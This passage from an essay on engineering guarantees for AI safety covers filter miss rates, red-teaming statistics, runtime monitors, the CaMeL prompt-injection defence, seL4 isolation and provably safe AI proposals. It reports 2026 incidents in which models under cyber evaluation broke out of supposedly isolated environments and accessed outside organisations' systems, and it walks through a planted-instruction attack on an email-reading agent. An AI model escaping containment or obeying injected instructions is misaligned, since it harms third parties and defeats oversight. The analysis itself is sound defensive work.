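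The best version of the probe, used alone, missed about 1.4% of a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their way of counting may understate this rate. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifiers' errors.

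### A miss rate beside the SIL ranges

A filter is a protective function, so its miss rate resembles a probability of failure on demand, though no miss rate would qualify a filter for a SIL grade by itself. Read as such probabilities, 1.4% and 3.30% would fall in the range for SIL 1, the loosest grade, and 10.60% would fall just outside it. SIL 2 would require fewer than one miss in a hundred.

The comparison is reasonable when harmful outputs arise by accident. For example, if a medical chatbot sometimes suggests a dangerous dose, testers who collect enough such cases from real use can estimate how often the filter misses one. The estimate is valid as long as the chatbot and its users stay roughly the same.

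The comparison fails when there is an attacker, as random testing does, because the attacker chooses the demands. A person trying to misuse a model searches for the filter's mistakes, whereas pressure in a chemical plant reaches a value that the shutdown code mishandles only by chance. Even if every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success, and the attacker could then repeat the successful attempt and share it. Operators can close accounts after repeated alarms and retrain the filter, but neither makes the measured rate an upper limit on how often attacks succeed.

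On TRACE, the filter YuFeng-XGuard-8B has an F1 score of 86% on final answers, but the score falls to 35% under the most damaging of ten attack strategies. The F1 score combines the share of harmful answers that a filter catches with the share of the answers it flags that are harmful.

For this reason Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the complete system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious weakness, which took them 30 hours to find. Attackers had found 13 in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that older rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. So the improvement is likely but not certain, even assuming the attempts were independent, which they were not.

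Nobody found an attack that made the complete system answer all eight target questions in substantial detail. The paid attackers had not found one for an earlier version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such trials measure how hard a weakness is to find, which is useful for assessing security, but they don't measure the failure rate per demand.

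### Could a perfect filter exist?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic filtering of a model's output, which judges the form of a text, from semantic filtering, which judges its meaning. They argue that semantic filtering can be undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. If a model writes computer code, for instance, whether the code is harmful depends on what it does when it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. A filter that could always tell whether code eventually does something harmful could be used to solve that problem.

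They also argue that a model that follows instructions well can express the same content in many forms, and a filter may not recognise all of them. They add that several acceptable outputs may combine into something unacceptable, which a filter that judges each output separately would not detect.

The undecidability argument applies to a filter that must be right about every possible program, so it rules out a filter for a general-purpose model that catches everything harmful and blocks nothing harmless. It doesn't rule out a filter that may raise false alarms, such as one that blocks all code it can't analyse. The aviation guidance on proof involves the same trade-off, because it requires a conservative model. The argument also doesn't rule out the list of 200 approved sentences, because checking whether a sentence is on the list only requires comparing text.

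*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that in some settings no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that in others no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. The proofs rely on an assumption common in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve in a reasonable time. The paper concludes that a safe system can't consist of an intelligent model with a separate judge attached, because the model itself has to have good judgment.

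Their filter has only black-box access, which means it can use the model's input and output but not the calculation in between. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal numbers, so the result does not rule it out, though it doesn't show that the probe is reliable either. The result also leaves open how well filters work on the prompts people actually send.

Worst-case results about verifying ReLU networks leave a similar gap, and verifiers have done far better in practice than those results might suggest. I expect that to be less reassuring for language models, because an attacker looks for the worst case, whereas nobody designs a collision adviser's networks to be hard to verify.

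Glukhov and colleagues conclude that harmful output is a security problem and that better classifiers alone will not solve it. Security engineers generally assume that some attacks will succeed, so they limit the damage those attacks can do. For a language model, that means controlling who can use it and which actions its output can trigger, regardless of the output's content.

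## Can a simple verified component keep an unverified AI safe?

Control engineers limit the damage from a component they can't trust by pairing it with a much simpler controller that they have verified. The simple controller takes command whenever the machine gets close to danger. This older design is called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while those systems were running.

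In a driverless car, a neural network would normally do the driving, and the fallback might only brake in a straight line. A monitor checks the car's position and speed many times a second, and a switching rule determines when the fallback takes over. Engineers must verify the fallback, the monitor and the rule, but the network can be as large and opaque as they like. The fallback only has to keep the car safe or bring it back to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't have to match the network's abilities.

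The system has to switch to its fallback controller before it breaches its safety limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system within those limits indefinitely. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is already outside this set, even though it hasn't crashed, because it can no longer stop in time.

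### When the brakes must take over

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's signal and the moment the brakes bite. The car needs

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop, so the fallback must engage at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

The proof is complete, but every number in it is an assumption. If the network can still accelerate at 3 m/s² during the half-second delay, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and needs about 57 metres to stop. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. Engineers usually allow for this by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres,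 and with a monitor set to brake at 50 metres it would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

For a car on a straight road, the recoverable set can be written in one line of algebra. For most machines it is much harder to work out, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies this difficulty as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids part of the problem by checking the fallback while the system runs instead of verifying it in advance. The monitor keeps the last escape plan that passed its check, and accepts a new command only if a safe escape plan would still exist afterwards. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe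 commands. The proof depends on the program that checks the plans, the model of how the aircraft move, and enough computing power to finish each check in time.

### Shields and barrier functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it tries many bad actions early in training. A shield is a monitor that blocks individual unsafe actions, both during and after training. The simulated cars in Cano Córdoba's work used such shields.

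A toy example shows how a shield works. A car moves along a row of cells. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and then it advances that many cells. Suppose its speed is 3 and there are six clear cells ahead. If it keeps its speed, it advances three cells and can then brake, advancing two cells and then one, which uses exactly six. If it speeds up to 4, it needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells to stop, so the shield blocks that action. If the car were at speed 3 with only two clear cells ahead, every action would end in a crash, so the shield has to block any earlier action that could lead there.

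For more complicated problems, a program can find such states by working backwards from the crashes. This is difficult because the number of states grows quickly with each added vehicle. A thousand distances and a hundred speeds make 100,000 combinations for one other vehicle, but 10 billion for two. Some shields also allow a small risk with each action, and these risks add up over an hour of driving.

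Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may then issue only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. This lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If h starts positive, it stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

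For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/(2a). If we ignore the half-second delay and set α to 0.5 per second, the inequality gives these limits at 20 m/s:

| Distance to obstacle | h | What the network may do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
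| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

A Simplex switch would not override the network until 40 metres and would then brake fully, whereas the barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. The guarantee requires that a permitted command always exists, and one does here because full braking keeps h constant.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system based on this theory on a modified F-16. No simple formula gives a fighter jet's equivalent of a braking distance, so the system predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began now. The current state counts as safe if the predicted flight stays within all limits and ends in a condition that the manoeuvre can maintain. As the aircraft nears the edge of this safe region, the system blends in more of the backup manoeuvre with the pilot's command,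 up to a complete override.

The team flew 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, position and acceleration. Every limit held, even when the pilot tried to break it. Fourteen trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, and the scenarios weren't a random sample. The flights are better evidence that the aircraft behaves enough like its model for the theory to apply. They tested supervision of a human pilot, though, and an AI pilot might push against the limits in ways a person wouldn't.

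Engineers disagree about whether to blend the two controllers' commands or switch between the controllers. Singletary and colleagues object that an abrupt switch takes authority away from the pilot and can be needlessly cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* favors switching for machines with little computing power, because blended control is difficult to certify formally and safety filters can make the controls chatter back and forth. Switching has a clear advantage for a safety standard because only one of two known controllers is in command at any moment.

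### The aviation standard

Aviation has a published practice for this design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for drones with functions that weren't developed under standards such as DO-178C, and it mentions machine learning as an example. The designer surrounds such a function with a monitor, a switch, one or more fallbacks and an "input manager" that checks incoming data. These parts must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. If a wrong command from a neural network could be catastrophic, the monitor must meet the strict requirements that the network can't.

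In return, the company can change the network after certification with much less new paperwork. This is a large benefit because companies retrain their networks often.

The standard also says that the system covers only conditions in which at least one monitor reliably detects trouble and at least one fallback reliably keeps the aircraft safe. The aircraft may not rely on the system in any other conditions. If a drone's monitor works day and night but its emergency landing works only in daylight, the drone has no coverage at night. The designer must also account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and should keep false alarms to an acceptable rate. ASTM adds that nobody should use the design to compensate for a poor complex function.

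The main example is a system that the US Air Force already uses on F-16s to prevent pilots from flying into the ground. The unassured component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When the system predicts an impact, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and gives control back once the aircraft is clear. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats the same roll-and-pull manoeuvre as a typical verified fallback. The design suits this problem because there is one danger, a stored map can show where it is, and almost the same escape works every time. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has no such escape, since braking hard may cause the car behind to hit it.

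### Do the failure rates multiply?

Suppose a network issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor fails to stop one unsafe command in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is

10^-3 per hour × 10^-4 per demand = 10^-7 per hour.

This rate is at the airliner limit for a hazardous condition but a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one. By the 3/n rule, testers could support the two figures with 3,000 hours of driving without an unsafe command and 30,000 simulated demands on the monitor without a failure. Testing the combined system directly would take 30 million hours.

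The reduction in testing time comes entirely from assuming that the monitor and the network fail independently. The safety of the combined system depends on how often the monitor fails on the commands that this particular network gets wrong, under the conditions in which those errors occur. Testers could measure that by waiting for real unsafe commands, but at one per 1,000 hours, collecting 30,000 would again take 30 million hours. So they test the monitor on invented demands and assume that it performs as well on real ones.

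Fog could make that assumption false. Suppose 1% of driving happens in fog, and the network and the monitor fail only in fog, each on 10% of foggy occasions. Each then fails on 0.1% of all occasions. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one occasion in a million, but the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Shared difficulties of this kind probably explain the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment.

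A monitor is more likely to be independent of the network it checks than their programs were of each other, because those programs all performed the same task. Checking a stopping distance is a different and easier task than driving, and the monitor can use radar while the network uses cameras. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants is software faults common to identical copies, and that diverse design is the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant learned components also tend to share faults.

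Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply without assuming that failures are independent. As in Rushby's formula for flight software, they work with the probability that the monitor is imperfect instead of its failure rate. Then

rate of accidents ≤ rate of unsafe commands × P(monitor is imperfect).

The multiplication is valid because a monitor's perfection doesn't vary with the situation. A perfect monitor works in fog as well as in sunshine, and the formula assumes that an imperfect one always fails. The method suits a monitor simple enough to prove correct, which rules out any neural network of useful size.

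If the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous flaw, as Rushby estimates for flight software, and the network issues an unsafe command every 1,000 hours, the accident rate is again 10^-7 per hour. To reach the catastrophic limit of 10^-9, the network would have to issue an unsafe command no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing that would take 300,000 hours without an unsafe command, or about four months for a hundred cars running day and night. No other argument so far would let a test programme show that a system meets the catastrophic limit.

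However, the formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of P(imperfect). A proof that the code meets its specification lowers that probability but doesn't rule out a missing requirement, and engineers must add the probability of random hardware failure separately. Littlewood and Rushby recognise that the assessor's doubts about the two factors may also be connected. If the safety assessment overlooked cyclists, for example, the network may be unsafe more often than estimated, and the monitor may be imperfect for the same reason.

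### Obstacles the monitor does not detect

A monitor can't brake for an obstacle that it doesn't detect. The 50-metre proof assumes that the monitor receives the correct distance, and in a car that distance often comes from another neural network. In that case, the verified monitor depends on an unverified component.

Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois have a partial answer, which Quanta Magazine described in *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* in January 2024. They assume perfect perception and prove that the vehicle is safe. Then they work out how much perception error the proof can tolerate. They call this limit a perception contract, and the vehicle is safe as long as its perception stays within it.

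For the braking monitor, a contract might require the measured speed to be accurate to within 1 m/s and the measured distance to within 10%. A car measured at 20 m/s could be travelling at 21 m/s, so it could need 54.6 metres to stop. The sensor could report 54.6 metres as 60, so the monitor must act when the reading falls to 60. The car brakes earlier than necessary most of the time, but the proof holds as long as sensor errors stay within the contract's limits.

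The guarantee that the network keeps to the contract is statistical, because Mitra's team estimates from data how often the network's error stays within the limits. This estimate has all the usual problems of sampling, including that data from one city's traffic may not represent another's. A contract on distance also does not protect a pedestrian whom the network misses completely, because there is no distance reading to correct. At the time of the article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing had tried it in simulation.

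An engineer can also reverse the rule, so that the monitor doesn't need to recognise obstacles. The car may go only as fast as it can stop within the space that its sensors have confirmed to be empty. If fog limits that space to 30 metres, the same braking figures allow 15 m/s. The car then slows even for an object that no network can identify. The rule still fails if a sensor reports occupied space as empty, or if something moves into the space too quickly, but detecting that an object is present is much easier to do reliably than identifying it.

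### Rules for software agents

An AI agent acts through tools, such as a program that sends an email or pays a bill. Ordinary code carries out each request, so engineers can put a monitor between the model and the tool. If a company lets an agent pay invoices, the monitor could refuse any payment to a supplier not on an approved list, any payment over £1,000, and any payment that would bring the day's total above £5,000. These rules hold whatever the model writes, for the same reason that a grammar holds in constrained decoding. Unlike an output filter, the monitor doesn't have to judge what a text means.

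*GURU* applies Simplex directly to such agents. The learned agents propose actions, and a rules engine determines whether to use their output or that of a validated program, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. Office software can often use a simpler fallback that aircraft can't, in which the agent stops and a person takes over. But the check has to come before every action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

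The rules can't prevent harm that looks like permitted business, such as paying a false invoice from an approved supplier. They also fail if the agent can get around them. For example, an agent that can run commands on a computer that stores the bank password could make payments without using the restricted payment tool.

An agent that reads emails and web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. Training a model to ignore such instructions lowers the risk but gives no guarantee. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead separates trusted from untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools.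 An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

Say a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The program is fixed before the system reads the email, so a planted instruction to delete files has no effect. An attacker could still replace Bob's address with another. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email, and a policy can forbid sending confidential files to such an address unless the user approves.

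According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, with a comparatively small reduction in completed tasks. The lost tasks are probably those whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever Bob asks in his email", since nobody can write that program in advance. Untrusted text can also still mislead the user, because a summary of a web page may repeat the page's false claims.

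### Isolation and the seL4 kernel

Both CaMeL and the payment rules assume that the model can't tamper with the code that checks it. Physical systems need the same separation. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that a Simplex system is safe only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system crash can therefore remove the protection entirely.

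An operating system's kernel controls access to memory and hardware. seL4 is a very small kernel with a mathematical proof that its C code, about 10,000 lines, behaves as its specification states. For some processors the proof extends to the machine code. Further proofs show that, with the right settings, a program can't change another program's data, block its access to resources or read its secrets without authorisation. The developers of seL4 report no functional defects in the verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. They have found defects in the unverified parts, which suggests that the verified code's record is due to the proof and not just to careful programming.

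seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually open about the rest. The proofs take for granted that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors are correct, and that another 1,200 lines start the kernel properly. The proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing, so one program might still learn something from how long another takes. The proofs also assume that no device other than the processor and its memory-management unit accesses memory directly, or that any such device behaves properly.

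This last assumption is a problem for AI, because a graphics processor normally accesses memory directly. Unless engineers verify its driver or restrict the device in some other way, the proof doesn't apply. It seems safer to run the network on a separate computer and use seL4 on the small computer that runs the monitor and controls the brakes or the bank account.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show what happens without such protection. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had tested its models' hacking abilities in an environment it regarded as highly isolated, with access only to a service for installing software. The isolation depended on third-party software with a previously unknown flaw, and it failed. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

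Random tests would not have shown how large this risk was, because the models searched persistently for a way out, as an attacker would. Littlewood and Rushby's formula still applies, because it already assumes that an imperfect barrier fails every time. For an AI that may work against its own containment, the goal is therefore to reduce the chance that the barrier has a flaw, and proof is one of the few ways to do that.

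Detection alone didn't help either. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity weeks earlier, on June 27, but the staff on call concluded that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). ASTM's standard requires the monitor to activate the fallback itself. An automatic pause might not have prevented the later breach, and false alarms would have interrupted some harmless research. But a paused evaluation does far less harm than a needless emergency stop on a motorway.

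OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had assumed that the test machines had no internet access and had told the models so, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without Anthropic or its partner knowing. Most runs probably never tested the isolation, so the rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't a probability of failure on demand, even though it looks like a SIL 4 figure.

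A verified kernel wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because it would have enforced the settings it received. seL4's proofs also depend on the right settings. For some versions, its developers provide a verified program that sets up access rights from a written description, but someone still has to write that description correctly. For a test like Anthropic's, the rule is simply that no route may lead from the test machine to the internet. Anthropic says the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner include live monitoring and careful validation of every internet path before a test.

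## Could the safety of a general-purpose AI system be proved as a whole?

Every guarantee so far covers one part of a system, such as a network, a text format or a monitor. Some researchers want a proof that covers everything an AI system might do to the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues expect AI to become at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to support a claim of safety with a calculated limit on that risk. Nobody has produced such a proof for a general-purpose system. The main obstacles are describing the world and defining harm, and better theorem proving would not remove them.

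### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to establish that

P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ δ,

where δ is a limit that society should ideally choose by collective deliberation. The AI system itself can remain a black box if the verifier checks each of its plans before anyone carries them out.

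Unlike proofs about single networks, this approach includes a world model. Property 3 of the collision adviser restricts the network's advice, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
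| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The grammar for thermostat commands would earn the top grade for world models, since its guarantee about the form of the text holds whatever happens in the outside world. For the verifier, grades 1 to 5 are all forms of testing, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider only grades 8 to 10 strong. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, because it also accepts guarantees that hold only as computing power grows without limit. A system could therefore qualify without having a numerical bound at any given time.

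Any limit depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose a controller acts once a second and ε is one in a million. The formula then guarantees a probability of at least 99.6% over an hour, but practically nothing over a year. To keep the risk below the airliner limit of one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be about 3 × 10^-13. By the 3/n rule, showing that from observation alone would take about 10^13 steps without an error, or 3 billion hours, which is as long as testing the controller directly would take.

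So the proof moves the work of testing from the AI to the model of the world that the proof relies on. That can still be a large gain, because one model can be used for many AI systems and some models, such as the laws of motion, have been tested for centuries. The gain is much smaller when the model is new.

### Machines that refuse to run unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed a more sweeping programme in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. AI would write both the code and the proof, while people would keep control of the specification and the program that checks proofs. This checker can be very short, and one they cite has 300 lines of Python.

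Secure hardware would apply the same kind of check to physical actions. Before a drone took off or a chip ran a program, a "provable contract" built into the device would check that the action met the rules. Higher-level contracts would govern changes to the rules, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed code to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A neural network would learn a task, and another AI would then extract the learned method and rewrite it as ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks have an advantage in learning a task but not in carrying it out. This conversion is the most doubtful step in the programme. Nobody has come close to rewriting a language model this way, and Ladner and Althoff struggled to prove that even a few features inside GPT-2 were stable.

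Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in their subtitle, where AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people in all areas. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

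That inference is valid only for the mathematical description of a system. If the axioms for a lock don't mention magnets, no proof can show that the lock stays shut near a magnet, but the real lock may stay shut anyway. For a computer with finite memory, every true property has a proof, though the proof may have to check every state. Just 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a system may be safe even though no one could write down the proof. It's also possible that no attacker ever finds the flaw in an unsafe system. The argument therefore works better as advice for systems that face intelligent attackers than as a theorem.

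### A DNA synthesis machine

Both papers use the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. A laboratory sends it a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine assembles the molecule. The danger is that someone orders the genome of a deadly virus.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the ambitious version, in which the specification requires the machine to reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept useful sequences. The world model relates the structure of molecules to disease. For each order, the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit.

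No such world model exists. Whether an unfamiliar virus is dangerous depends on which cells it enters, how the immune system reacts and how it spreads. In 2022, biologists considered it an achievement to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one bacterial cell with a genome reduced to fewer than 500 genes. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that have to be learned from data.

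They also mention a narrower version, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose the list contains the smallpox genome, which has about 186,000 letters, and the machine must reject any order that shares a run of 50 letters with it. The three parts are now manageable:

- The specification is a single rule about text.
- The world model covers only the machine itself, including the path from the order to the hardware that assembles the DNA.
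- The verifier proves that the screening code applies the rule correctly and that no order can reach the hardware without passing through it.

There are about 10^30 possible runs of 50 letters, so a harmless order would almost never match by chance, but an order for a harmless relative of the virus might match. Programmers could prove the code correct with existing methods, as the developers of seL4 did for a whole kernel.

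The narrow guarantee doesn't cover a dangerous virus that is missing from the list. A stricter machine would make only sequences that a regulator had approved and signed, much as a chatbot could be limited to 200 approved sentences. This would remove the need to build a theory of disease into the machine, but the regulator would still need one to decide which sequences to approve.

Either rule also fails if the owner can bypass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs to run. Ideally, they want proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an unsolved problem. Some of the disagreement about provably safe DNA machines seems to come from critics having the ambitious version in mind while supporters mean the narrow one.

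### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Critics of these proposals object that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not physical objects. A proof that a drone can't hit anyone is a proof about equations that are supposed to describe the drone. A worn motor, an unexpected gust or a badly soldered wire can make those equations wrong. On this view, a calculation about a physical machine can only be an estimate.

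Supporters accept that every proof is conditional on a model. Dalrymple and colleagues add three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

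The last reply is correct, and assumptions are easier to check once engineers have written them down, but that doesn't make them true. The second reply is weaker because an attacker needs to know about only one vulnerability, while a defender needs to know that there are none.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set.

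This works well for some machines. Suppose an AI controls a power grid whose largest power station supplies 1,000 megawatts. The model can allow any one station to fail at any moment, without predicting which, and the verifier can prove that the controller always holds enough reserve to replace it. But the proof assumes that only one station fails at a time. In August 2019, Britain lost a gas-fired power station and much of the output of a wind farm almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The combined loss exceeded the reserve, and about a million customers lost power.

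For a chatbot, the same approach gives a useless result. If the model allows users to do anything with an answer, almost any useful answer could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject it.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible, partly because a future revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physical theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. That seems sufficient, since no likely discovery in physics will change how a car brakes. Uncertainty about how worn the brakes are is a far bigger problem. Goertzel also suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing power, and the replies don't resolve that objection.

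Critics also ask why today's drones and DNA machines come with no such proof, since a manufacturer that could prove its drones harmless would have a strong commercial reason to do so. Supporters blame the cost of expert labour, which they expect AI to reduce. This is a good explanation for software, where the specification is often clear and the proof is the expensive part. It doesn't explain why the ambitious DNA machine has no proof, because that proof would need a model of the immune system, which cheaper labour would not supply.

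Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for mathematical modelling but weaker evidence for proof, because engineers combined their theory with safety margins and inspections instead of formally proving that a bridge would stand. A rate of 0.4% per decade is also about 5 × 10^-8 per hour, roughly 50 times the limit for one catastrophic condition on an airliner.

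### Writing down what counts as harm

Even simple specifications can omit something important. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must output a list in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier will correctly prove that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

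A specification for a general-purpose assistant would have many more such gaps, and nobody knows where they are. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person and the world. A rule against giving advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid this problem, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

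An easily measured substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, may work until a capable system optimises against it. A chatbot could lower that number by discouraging people from complaining. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem either, because even unlimited data usually fits several sets of preferences.

Supporters respond by choosing properties that are easier to define. An engineer can't define what every pedestrian looks like to a camera, but can require that the whole car not hit anything. Engineers can also write cautious specifications that forbid more than necessary. AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases that one allows and another forbids, so that people can decide which is right.

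Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is true, but a flawed objective does more damage to a proof. A developer who trains a chatbot on examples can test it, find bad behaviour and train it again without claiming to have covered everything. A proof of safety has to cover everything, so an omission in the specification undermines the whole result.

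The problem remains even when the system deals only with software. A company could specify that an agent must never damage anyone else's computer, but proving this would require a world model that accurately describes every server the agent might contact. Any of those servers could have an unknown flaw that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. Proving that the company's own server rejects unauthorised requests is far more realistic.

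### Does undecidability rule it out?

Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. His result rules out a perfect filter for harmful code. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

*On Controllability of AI* goes further and claims that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. The proofs about seL4 show that this is wrong as a general claim about programs. Rice's theorem implies that no single method works for every program, but engineers can choose which programs they write. A loop that counts down from ten stops, even though no method can determine for every loop whether it stops. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware wouldn't have to decide anything difficult either, because it would only check the proof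 that came with a program and refuse to run the program if the proof was missing or wrong.

But the hardware would also block safe programs that nobody had managed to prove safe. It would block today's language models, whether or not they are safe, because their developers didn't design them to be provable. A single pass through a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so a complete verifier could settle the question if it had enough time, and Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle. An agent that runs indefinitely and writes programs for itself is much closer to the situation that the theorem describes.

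### What would make a car provably safe?

An exchange about driverless cars shows how much the two sides disagree about what "guarantee" means. The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* presents cars as a practical example of the approach. Its design combines a verified kernel, sensors with measured failure rates, and a verified monitor that enforces a set of driving rules on the neural network.

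The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. RSS turns ideas such as a safe following distance into formulas. For a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed w, the minimum gap is

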